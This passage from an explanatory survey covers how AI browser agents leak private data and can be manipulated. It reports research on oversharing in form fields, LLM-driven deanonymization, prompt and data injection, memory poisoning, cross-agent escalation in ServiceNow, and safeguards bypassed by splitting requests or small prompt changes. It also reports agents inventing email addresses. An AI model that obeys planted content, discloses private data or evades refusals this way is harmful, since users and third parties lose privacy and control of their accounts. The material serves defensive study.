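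2. The agent reads other private material on the way, which stays in its working context.
3. Help text beside the form's optional fields suggests that more information would be useful, and the agent submits some of what it has just read.

The operator controls only the fields, the help text and the error messages. All of the text is visible, and it contains no instructions for the agent to open an account or abandon its task. On the manipulated travel form, for instance, the help text reads: "If billing details may affect handoff, an invoice or card note can help."

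Cheong and colleagues tested this on mock websites with invented users. The tasks were a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. They used three agent frameworks (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) and six main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with ten runs for each combination they tested. Before the tests, they fixed which fields each task strictly required, and they counted anything sensitive an agent submitted beyond those fields as unauthorised disclosure.

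The average disclosure score was about 37%. It combines scores of 36.2% for the user's own data and 38.6% for data about other people, both for completed tasks only, so it is not the percentage of runs in which agents leaked data. The score for the user's own data averages the share of the scenario's sensitive categories that the agent disclosed and the share of the total category weight that those disclosures carry. The score for other people's data is the share of the available third-party details that the agent submitted.

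The travel scenario, for example, has five categories, with weights from 2 to 5 that add up to 18. An agent that submits the user's loyalty details (weight 3) and payment details (weight 5) has disclosed two of the five categories (40%) and 8 of the 18 points of weight (44%). Its score for that run is 42%.

The frameworks differed widely. DoBrowser, a commercial browser extension, scored between 66% and 79% for the user's own data on every task except the job application. Agent-E scored much lower on most tasks, but it completed only 10% to 20% of them, so it often failed before it submitted anything.

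Cheong and colleagues call the information gap the main cause of these disclosures. Their results support this for some tasks. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% when the summary contained everything the form required and 58% when one item was missing. On the medical form, its score rose from 45% to 81%. In the travel booking, however, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing. When an item was missing, they concentrated on the required fields and left the optional ones blank. In the job application, the missing item was an email address, and three models invented one in every run.

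The help text alone could also cause disclosure. When the agents had the full materials for the product return, with no gap to fill, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3% on a plainly worded form and 92% on the manipulated one. It seems safer to treat the gap and the help text as two causes, either of which may be enough. When Cheong and colleagues removed both, agents completed 83% of tasks, and the remaining runs failed because of execution errors, not disclosure.

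There is also some doubt about the word "unauthorised". The user told the agent to "start with" the summary and also said where the other materials were. A human assistant might reasonably take that as permission to look further, though it is harder to read it as permission to put a relative's phone number in an optional field.

### Rules for the agent and a check before submission

Cheong and colleagues also gave the agent explicit rules listing the sources it could use and the fields it could submit. The agent was supposed to leave a field blank if it could not fill it from those sources. The rules express the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task requires, but they were only instructions, and the software did not block the agent from breaking them.

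The rules helped in this test, although the 77% figure that Cheong and colleagues report makes them appear to have doubled the leakage. The paper describes this figure as the share of completed tasks in which disclosure persisted, but its detailed results indicate a share of all runs. The agent completed the task without unauthorised disclosure in 23.3% of runs, and the 77% covers the rest, including runs in which the agent failed the task and disclosed nothing. The corresponding figure without the rules is about 90%.

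| Figure | What it measures | Runs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Average disclosure score | Completed tasks only, without a defence |
| 77% | Share of runs in which the agent failed the task, disclosed something, or both | All runs, with explicit rules |
| 96% | Reduction in the disclosure scores | Completed tasks only, with a check before submission |

Under the rules, agents completed only about 30% of tasks. If that average covers the same runs as the 23.3%, roughly one completed task in five still involved a disclosure. This estimate is approximate because the paper gives two completion rates for the condition without rules, 41% and 53%. The main drawback of the rules was that agents failed more tasks. In the travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 became so cautious that they entered placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields, and the website rejected every form they submitted.

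The 96% figure is for a defence that Cheong and colleagues call submission-time verification. Before the agent submits a completed form, a separate model compares each field with the user's summary and clears any optional field whose content does not come from the summary. They tested it in BrowserUse with three models. The average score fell from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's own data and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's data. Agents completed 65% of tasks with or without the check, because it never changes a required field.

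Exempting required fields weakens the check. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote private details into a required field, such as an employer's name under "professional experience", and the check let them through. A dishonest website operator could also mark every field they want filled as required. Cheong and colleagues did not test this, because their manipulated forms had the same required fields as the plain ones.

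The check also needs a short document that defines what the agent may disclose. The researcher who wrote "the dates are in my mail" has authorised the agent to read her whole mailbox. Comparing the form with her mailbox would show that a detail came from there, but not whether the airline should have it.

### Judging what is too much

Each of these studies defines a leak differently. Wang and colleagues compare origins, Lin and colleagues check whether the user requested a field or the task needed it, and Cheong and colleagues count everything sensitive outside the required fields. A more general test is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in 2004 and 2009. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. The theory describes each flow by the type of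 data, who sends it, whom it is about, who receives it, and the terms of sharing, such as in confidence or for one purpose only.

In the Lisbon trip example, the researcher put the hospital visit in her calendar to plan her own time. The agent can respect that purpose by searching for flights on other days without telling the airline, which has no part in her medical care, about the appointment. If she needs a wheelchair at the airport, that is also health information, but passengers normally tell the airline, so the agent can appropriately share it there, though not on the forum. A list of "sensitive" facts that the agent must never mention would fail in one of these cases, because including health information would block the wheelchair request and omitting it would let the agent disclose the hospital visit.

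The test can also rule out sharing data that is hardly secret. For example, her department sent her a note about the travel budget so she could plan within it. The agent may use the amount to choose a flight, but the organisers have no reason to know it.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) presents a benchmark based on contextual integrity, with no attacker. In each of its 117 scenarios, an agent with access to everyday apps, such as a calendar, a messenger and a shopping list, has to produce something for a particular recipient. The scenario specifies which items the result must contain and which it must leave out. In one scenario, a user wants to send a colleague the office supply items from a list that also contains personal shopping.

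The 15 agents Goel and Gurevych tested leaked in 68% of scenarios on average, with rates ranging from 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average would be lower in ordinary use, because the search software that created the scenarios tried many candidates on other models and favoured those in which a model completed the task and leaked. Goel and Gurevych therefore use the results to rank the agents, not to estimate how often they leak in practice.

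The ranking shows that an agent can do these tasks well and still leak data. Grok 4.3 included everything necessary in 79% of scenarios, almost as many as Claude Opus 4.7 with 81%, but it leaked in 92% of scenarios. An agent can evidently do the tasks without telling the recipient everything it sees.

### Where people would disagree

Benchmark designers have to decide in advance what belongs in a message, and people do not always agree on that. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 169 participants each judge ten of 60 situations in which someone passes on private information against common norms. For each situation, participants marked each of nine versions of the message as acceptable or not. The versions ranged from general to very detailed and from anonymous to fully identifying. Participants took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person the message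 was about. The sharer was a human for some participants and an AI agent for others.

People accepted fewer of the detailed and identifying versions, but they differed on how much a message could reveal. One participant would let a friend's agent tell a mutual friend about the participant's traumatic experience in general terms, but objected when the message gave more detail. So even a disclosure that breaks a common norm can be acceptable to the person it concerns. Participants were also less tolerant of identifying details when an AI agent shared them. The situations were hypothetical and a language model had written the messages, so people might react differently to a message about their own lives.

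Such differences would show up quickly on the trip. If the researcher has to miss a dinner on Tuesday, some people would want their agent to mention a medical appointment as a courtesy, and others would be appalled. Some would name the conference in the forum question to get better answers, while others would not want to tell strangers where they will be late at night.

*GapLeak* scores disclosures more strictly than many travellers would. It counts a loyalty number in an optional field as unauthorised, although a frequent flyer might be annoyed if the agent left it out. The 37% therefore probably includes data that some users would have given gladly.

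Sharing data about other people is harder to judge, because the user's preferences alone do not determine whether it is appropriate. On the plainly worded medical form, agents that had the full materials submitted between 89% and 100% of the available third-party details, mostly family contacts. Clinics routinely ask for an emergency contact, and many relatives would expect to be named. A travel site has much less reason to receive such details. On the plainly worded travel booking form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted 82% of the third-party details and GPT-5.4 submitted none.

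Suppose that a colleague is also flying to Lisbon and has sent the researcher his phone number so that they can share a taxi. The airline's form has a field for a backup contact, and her agent finds his number in her mail. Passing it to the airline would change both who has the number and what it is used for. If the agent asks for her approval first, she may see no harm in it and say yes, and her colleague might never learn that the airline has his number.

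## What can be inferred once data from several sources is combined?

Suppose the researcher's agent posts a question on the forum without her name, budget or booking code: "Flying in from Graz late on Wednesday and speaking about coral reefs on Thursday morning. Does the last train wait for delayed flights?" She would probably approve every word. But the conference's published programme lists each speaker's university, and only one speaker that morning comes from Graz. Anyone who compares the two pages can tell who is asking. If she has used the same forum account before, they can also link her name to her earlier posts.

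Combining sources can also reveal a secret about someone whose name is already known. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of an agent with access to a user's calendar, location data and public health records. The calendar shows a meeting with a Dr. Smith, the location data places the user in a medical building, and combining both with the health records reveals that the user is being treated for a specific condition. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, use the established term "mosaic effect" for cases where pieces of information from different contexts, none of them sensitive alone, together reveal something that no single source contains.

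Permission checks don't prevent either inference because each check covers only one source. The diagnosis appears in neither the calendar nor the location data, so no access rule covers it. The forum and the conference programme are public, so reading them requires no permission.

### How three ordinary facts can single out one person

Take a city of 1,000,000 people and an anonymous post whose writer plays in an amateur orchestra, keeps bees and speaks Portuguese. Suppose that one resident in 500 plays in such an orchestra, one in 200 keeps bees and one in 50 speaks Portuguese. Thousands of people fit each description. If the three attributes are independent, meaning that having one makes a person no more or less likely to have another, the expected number who fit all three by chance is

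$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.2$$

If the writer lives in the city, she fits the description, and on average 0.2 other residents do too. The chance that nobody else fits is about 82%. Someone who finds every matching resident and picks one at random will be right about 91% of the time.

This result depends heavily on the attributes being independent. Suppose the post mentions a violin, which one person in 200 also owns, instead of bees. Half of the city's 2,000 orchestra players might own a violin, so 1,000 people would have both attributes, where independence would predict 10. If one in 50 of them speaks Portuguese, 20 people fit the description, a hundred times as many as before. For attributes $A$, $B$ and $C$ in a population of $N$, the correct number of matches is $N \cdot P(A) \cdot P(B \mid A) \cdot P(C \mid A, B)$, where each later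 term is the share among people who already have the earlier attributes. Correlation can also make a person easier to find. If beekeepers rarely join orchestras, someone who does both stands out even more.

The 91% also assumes that the writer lives in the city. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula for precision, the share of named people who are the right ones, when some of the people sought are not among the candidates at all:

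$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi m + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of writers who live in the city. For those writers, $t$ is how often the search returns the right person and $m$ is how often it returns a wrong one. For writers who live elsewhere, $f$ is how often it returns anyone. In the orchestra example, $t$ is about 0.91, $m$ 0.09 and $f$ 0.18. If only one writer in ten lives in the city, precision drops to about 34%. Mistakes in the facts weaken the search further. If each of the three facts has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time.

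### What agents add to older record linkage

Researchers have long known that a few ordinary facts can identify people. Lermen and colleagues recall that Sweeney found ZIP code, birth date and gender enough to single out 87% of the US population, and that Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. These methods needed data in matching tables. When the evidence was ordinary writing, an investigator had to read it, and identifying most people this way would have taken too long.

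An agent can read a piece of writing, search for people who might have written it, and compare them. Chen and colleagues describe an example in which a social media user posts an acceptance email from a security conference, with the name masked, and calls it a "first paper". Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform shows which city it came from. The agent finds that the city has only one university, then gets the user's name by looking for a first author from that university in the conference's public list of accepted papers.

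Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but lower the cost of using them. Agents can also outperform older software. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the Netflix problem. In the version with the least information about each person, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

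### Outsiders who search public sources

In the orchestra example, the outsider needs no access to the writer's accounts. Lermen and colleagues tested this situation with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous, because they had not hidden their identities.

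Lermen and colleagues also built a faster method for large collections, which turns each profile into a list of numbers, finds the most similar profiles, and has a language model choose among them. They tested it by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When set to answer only if it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right, it found 45.1% of the matches, while an adaptation of the older Netflix method found 0.1%. Because the newer method can decline to answer, it is less affected when the right account is missing from the pool. For a related test on Reddit, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, the method could find 9% of the possible matches with 90% of its answers right.

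Another of their tests shows that two profiles of the same person become much easier to link as they share more small facts. They split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

People who share information under a promise of anonymity face the same risk. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews about how professionals use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and asked an agent to find the publications. The agent succeeded for six interviews, taking about four minutes and costing less than $0.50 for each. A thesis identifies the interviewee because it has only one author, but a paper with several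 authors only narrows the possibilities. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts released and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those matches, because the dataset does not include the names. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, therefore had a model write 822 similar interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers and tested 15 configurations of language models, most with web search. The five best identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the agents named that person 91% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the right page. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without searching, from what they had learned in training.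 Everyone in the test had a public presence, so these rates do not apply to the general population.

An agent can collect many details about an account's owner even when it doesn't find a name. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a group of GPT-4 agents on the public posts of 250 very active Reddit users and obtained an average of 86 attributes per user. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with nearly all of it, although they could judge only whether the posts supported each attribute, since they didn't know the users. The researchers then searched LinkedIn for people who matched the attributes of the ten users who seemed easiest to identify. They found fewer than five candidates for each, and for one user, only one person matched on location, occupation, education and gender.

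Du and colleagues also noticed that people who disclosed sensitive matters tended to reveal little about their identity, and vice versa. A woman might discuss her divorce on one account and her profession on another. Keeping them separate no longer protects her if an agent can tell that both accounts are hers.

An outsider can also start from a name. With the consent of 30 computer scientists, Chen and colleagues gave an agent only each person's name and institution. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected an average of 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, 93% of them correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. The researchers chose scientists because they publish so much about themselves, which makes this close to a worst case. Chen and colleagues also asked 60 other people about such searches. These respondents rated combined profiles as more invasive than single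 inferences but disagreed on whether investigating public information is an invasion at all. Contextual integrity is one way to explain their unease, since people published each fact for a purpose that did not include the profile.

### Masking, refusing and limiting searches

One defence is to remove identifying details before publishing a text, and another is to make the agent refuse. Wen and Li tested both with 12 model configurations on 143 of their interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one configuration had solved, which is why the agents did so well without a defence.

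| Defence | Interviewees identified, on average | Text changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | None |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replace details with plausible false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |
| Instruct the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% | None |

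Masking names is common practice, but the strongest model, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the interviewees after their names were masked. A role, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. False details protected interviewees better, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right candidate. The last column understates the loss, because changing less than 1% of an interview can make it useless to a researcher who needs accurate facts. Wen and Li did not measure this loss.

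The instruction not to identify anyone worked best on average, but the results varied widely. Two configurations stopped naming the right person altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick named the right person slightly more often than before. In 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, it had still found the name during its search. In 58%, its answer described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details, which a reader can use to finish the search by hand.

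An outsider would not give his own agent this instruction, so the model's provider would have to enforce it. Li got around existing safeguards by splitting the task into harmless, normal requests, such as summarising a text and looking for a matching publication. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a post about the same research, Lermen reports that agents sometimes refused, but that small changes to the prompt overcame this. He adds that people can remove the safeguards from open models entirely. A provider could refuse the individual steps too, but then the researcher's agent could no longer, for example, read a paper and find out which speaker at the conference wrote it.

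Websites could also limit how much data one visitor can retrieve. Lermen and colleagues suggest rate limits, detection of automated collection and restrictions on bulk exports, but did not test them. These limits should make it harder to build a pool of 89,000 profiles, though they would also somewhat hinder archives and researchers who collect data for good reasons. They would do much less to protect a single targeted person. Wen and Li allowed at most ten searches per interview, and some of their five best configurations sent all their queries in one round. A limit low enough to stop those agents would also block most people doing an ordinary hotel search.

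### When the user's own agent infers too much

The researcher's agent may draw conclusions she did not request, even though it is not trying to expose anyone. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark, InferLink, in which the agent is told to identify people in some tasks and to do ordinary analysis in others. Agents linked records to individuals in both kinds of task, though more often when asked to. An agent that reads the forum for travel advice might similarly work out which of the anonymous posters is her colleague.

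The agent's messages to others can also reveal these conclusions. *InferPriv* (2026), a benchmark of 950 cases, tests whether an assistant's replies contain clues from which the recipient could infer something sensitive about the user. Suppose the researcher asks her agent to confirm to the organisers that she will attend the conference dinner. The agent has seen a prescription in her mail and the hospital visit in her calendar, so it also asks for a low-salt meal and a seat near the exit. A filter that looks for the name of an illness would find nothing in this message, but the organisers could still guess that she has a health problem.

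Such inferences often extend to people other than the user. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) examined what a language model inferred from people's own phones and classified 23.9% of the inferences as about the user or someone close to them.

Banning the agent from combining sources would prevent all of this, but the agent could then not arrange the trip. A narrower rule would let it send combined data only to people who may see every part of that data. The organisers would then not receive a message based on her calendar. The rule would not have stopped the forum question, because she was willing to make each detail in it public.

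### Agents that each hold a fragment

The fragments may also belong to different agents, each of which answers questions about its own data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One holds the name that goes with each customer number, another holds each customer number's purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker's agent asks each a harmless-looking question and finds that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. It infers that he is worried about his heart, which no single agent's data shows.

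Patil and colleagues invented 119 scenarios of this kind. Each contained a sensitive conclusion and a harmless one, and reaching either required answers from several agents. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, whereas a real attacker would first have to work out which agent holds which information. The test therefore approximates the most that could leak. The researchers always used the model Qwen3-32B to generate the questions, but varied the model and the defence used for the answering agents.

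The first number in each cell below is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the share of harmless ones in which the questioner succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| A list of sensitive combinations | 36% / 76% | 34% / 67% | 76% / 64% |
| The list and a record of earlier questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
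| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| One agent votes several times, and any "no" blocks the answer | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Agents share their histories and vote, and any "no" blocks the answer | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

Even with plain reasoning, the baseline for judging the defences, agents failed on about a third of harmless questions. A list of forbidden combinations barely helped Qwen and Gemini. An agent that sees only its own part of the exchange can't easily tell when a combination is about to become complete. Estimating the questioner's intentions blocked far more leaks, but it lowered Qwen's and Gemini's success rates on harmless questions by 12 to 13 percentage points and GPT-5's by only two.

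Sharing histories blocked most leaks without measurably reducing harmless answers. It is the most promising of these defences, though its lead is small. Patil and colleagues also scored pairs of questions, counting a pair as correct only if the harmless question succeeded and the sensitive one failed. Sharing got 53% to 62% of pairs right, depending on the model. With Qwen, it got 53%, while a single agent that voted several times got 57%.

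Sharing also has a drawback that the table leaves out. To protect John, the pharmacy's agent and the insurer's agent would have to tell each other what they have disclosed about him, which brings together data that had been kept separate. They would also need to recognise the attacker if he used a different name with each of them, and someone would have to list the dangerous combinations in advance. Agents within one company could meet these conditions, but the forum and the conference in Lisbon have no such arrangement, and anyone can read their pages without asking an agent.

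## How can content on one service change what the agent does on another?

The attacker may gain more by using the researcher's accounts than by taking her data. A stranger on the Lisbon forum cannot log in to her airline account, but her agent can, and it also reads the forum. A post there could get the agent to cancel her flight or pay for a second seat without the attacker seeing any of her data. Paying and cancelling are consequential actions, meaning actions that use the authority of the user's account.

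A forum post can change what an agent does on another service by giving it an instruction, or only a false fact that it relies on. The false fact may stay in the agent's memory until a later task. An agent with few permissions may also pass a planted request to an agent with more.

### An instruction that acts in another account

An older attack on websites, cross-site request forgery, has the same result without an agent:

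1. A user logs in to her bank's website, which stores a cookie in her browser.
2. She visits the attacker's page.
3. That page makes her browser send a request to the bank, such as a completed transfer form.
4. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, and the bank makes the transfer as if she had ordered it.

The same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading the bank's reply, but the attacker doesn't need the reply. Websites commonly block such forged requests by putting a secret value, called a token, in their forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. The attacker's page cannot read the bank's form, so it cannot supply the token. Zverev and colleagues count these tokens among the web's mature defences.

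The token doesn't protect against a misled agent. A planted instruction can send the agent to the airline's real cancellation form, which already contains the token. When the agent submits the form as a customer would, the browser sends the token with it. The airline receives a valid request from its own page, within the researcher's session.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this cross-origin action forgery. They consider it possible on ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet if an attacker finds an instruction that the agent obeys. They demonstrated it only on Claude for Chrome, and without a working injection. In their test, a frame from one site contained instructions to change the surrounding page, which came from another site. Claude asked for confirmation, the researchers answered "Yes", and Claude ran a script that added "Summary Done!" to the surrounding page.

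Claude for Chrome was the only product they tested that ran its own scripts. It is a browser extension with permission to access every site, so the browser did not stop it from changing the outer page. The demonstration only added two words to a test page, which is a much smaller action than cancelling a flight, and it doesn't show that an attacker could get Claude to do this without the user's consent.

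Zverev and colleagues tested more serious actions in MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked mock websites with 470 pages. Half of its 56 attacks aim to trigger an action in the user's account, and 13 of those start on one site and act on another. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers data theft, between 58% and 98% of the planted instructions succeeded without a defence, depending on the model. Once a model had read a planted instruction, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's, so these rates measure how exposed an agent is if its model obeys, not how often models obey.

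### False data with no instruction

In data injection, an attacker plants false or carefully chosen data, without an instruction, to steer the agent's decision. The researcher told her agent to book the flight if it costs less than 400 euros. If a fake travel site lists a fare of 390 euros and adds 80 euros in fees after payment, the agent follows her rule but relies on a false price. Similarly, a false review can change which hotel the agent picks, and a false address can change where it sends a parcel.

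Attackers can often plant such data on a legitimate site. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, assumes an attacker who can write reviews, influence the ratings attached to them and supply a seller's product details, but who cannot access the shop's systems or its payment service.

MicroNet includes six data injection attacks. For these, Zverev and colleagues left the model's choices alone, so the results do reflect how models behave. They ran each attack five times per model, without a defence:

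| Model | Successful attacks out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 |

Current models are clearly vulnerable, but six attacks are too few to rank them reliably. The benchmark also doesn't test a case like the forum post, where a false fact on one site leads to an action on another. Its three cross-site attacks are designed to disclose data, and the three designed to cause an action each stay within one site.

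Deceptive content can also make an agent less careful. In *DIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, agents under attack searched, filtered and scrolled less. They sometimes completed more tasks than they did without an attack, because they reached a final choice sooner, whether or not it was right. A high completion rate can therefore hide a successful manipulation.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study a narrower kind of data injection, in which the attacker's text passes for information that the agent has good reason to trust. Examples are the name of a comment's author and the label that identifies a button. They express the difference from instruction injection in two formulas. Let $I$ be the agent's instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text,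 with $\|$ marking where that text is added. In instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In their form of data injection, it behaves almost as if that text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

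The left side is the same in both cases because the attacker has only written something into untrusted content, such as a review. In the second case, the agent continues with the user's task, so nothing in its plan looks wrong.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on three products that can operate web pages: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. A user asks for a summary of a product's reviews, one of which the attacker has written. The attacker's review misleads the agent about which button is which, so when the agent tries to show more of a review, it presses "Buy Now" instead. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click but did not specify which button it would press. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which labels buttons with random codes that an attacker cannot easily predict.

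A similar attack used a GitHub comment to reach the user's own computer. A developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended there. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine. The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

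Choi and colleagues tested six models on their own and misled them in 33% to 100% of attempts with web page data, and in 31% to 43% with data in JSON, a common format for tool results. Filters that search for commands find none in this misleading data. In one set of tests, defences that kept the success rate of instruction injection below 1% let through up to 50% of these attacks.

Some of these deceptions would work on people too. A traveller who reads a false claim that the last train leaves at eleven might also book an earlier flight. The purchase is a different kind of failure, because a person looking at the page would see that the button says "Buy Now".

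### False content that stays in memory

Some products save past conversations and use them in later tasks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The user visits a page that imitates her bank's website and gives a false phone number, and the agent reads it.
2. The product saves the page's content in the chat history.
3. Weeks later, the user asks for her bank's phone number, and the agent gives her the false one.

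The agent may well recognise the page as fake when it first reads it. But by the time the user asks for the number, it may no longer be able to tell which details came from the fake page and which from the real bank. The attack needs no planted instructions, so training a model to resist them doesn't prevent it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner observed that Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined facts from different sites in their saved history, which this attack requires. They did not carry out the attack, but they infer that a page falsely stating that Alice likes monkeys might have added monkeys to her list of animals.

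In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran memory attacks on agents with a separate memory store. They planted false notes about the user's habits in ordinary emails, code comments and product descriptions, and the agents saved them. In one example, the agent saved false notes that the user regularly uploads files automatically and keeps private ones in a separate folder. When the user later asked the agent to post each line of a text file publicly, it posted every line, including one that contained a social security number.

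The attacks' success rates across the six models ranged from 35% with Llama 3.1 to 67% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt to add a malicious task through planted instructions, but still failed in 39% of the memory cases. This may be because a saved note looks like something the agent knows about its user, while a strange request on a web page looks out of place.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Jiang and colleagues selected harmful tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused, but other models might have carried out some of them even without the false notes. The notes also described the user's preferences, which may influence an agent more than a false phone number would.

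The delay makes such attacks hard to trace. If the researcher's agent saves a false address for the conference hotel from the forum in March and sends a deposit there in May, the log of the May task will contain no visit to the forum.

### A request that passes to a better-privileged agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal records. Its Now Assist agents can call on each other when one cannot complete a task alone. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such platforms, found that a planted request could spread from one agent to another this way (The Hacker News, November 2025).

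Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. The attack then took four steps:

1. A user with few rights filed a ticket. Its text told any agent reading it to copy the contents of another ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it could not do so itself.
2. An administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket.
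3. That agent read the planted text and called on the second agent for help.
4. The second agent copied the confidential text into the new ticket, where the user who had filed it could read it.

The user did not have permission to open the confidential ticket, but the agents did because by default they run with the rights of the person who starts the task, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to send data out by email.

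This is another confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file, except that the authority is split between two agents. The agent that read the planted text could not change records, so someone checking only its permissions would have considered it fairly harmless. The default settings made the combination possible because they put agents deployed to the same chat channel on one team, where they can find each other.

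ServiceNow replied that the system was working "as designed", according to Costello's account in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks, but the feature was still on by default in early 2026.

ServiceNow's reported reply is accurate in a narrow sense, because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets, the agents acted with the administrator's rights, and each permission check worked as designed. But the design also lets anyone who can file a ticket use those rights, which few customers would expect. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells a product that monitors for such attacks, but ServiceNow's reply confirms the behaviour. The tests covered only one platform and don't show how often real attackers have used the method.

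A similar arrangement at the conference could affect the researcher. If the organisers use one agent to sort incoming mail and another to change hotel reservations, a stranger's email to the first agent might lead the second to cancel her room, even if her own agent has made no mistake.

### Ordinary steps that do harm together

A harmful result doesn't require a suspicious step. Suppose that an attacker has written several posts on the forum, and the researcher's agent goes through this sequence after booking her flight:

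| Step | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|
| The agent reads that the conference has a travel desk, with an email address. | The researcher asked it to read the forum. |
| It enters this address as the contact for her airline booking. | Travellers often give an organiser's or colleague's address. |
| It reads that there will be a rail strike on the day she arrives. | Advice from the forum may affect the choice of flight. |
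| It cancels the flight, accepts a voucher and looks for an earlier one. | Customers change flights, and the fare allows it. |
| The airline sends the voucher to the contact address. | The airline uses the address on the booking. |

The address belongs to the attacker, who now has the voucher. Checking each step separately would miss the attack, because the address in the second step is valid and the researcher's account is allowed to cancel the booking in the fourth. To detect the harm, a check would have to connect the steps and show that the airline sent something valuable to an address supplied by a stranger.

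Jiang and colleagues tested attacks that spread a malicious task over several steps. In one example, a user asks the agent to read a web page. Text on the page directs the agent to search the user's inbox for two codes, and text in the inbox directs it to the attacker's page. That page describes an error and presents changes to the user's Slack workspace as the fix. Searching the inbox makes the later steps look like part of the job.

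They compared this method with a single planted instruction to put the attacker's task first. They also tested gradual drift in a mock web shop, where planted text in search results and product descriptions draws the agent away from the user's goal, for instance from finding the lowest price to choosing a certain brand. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

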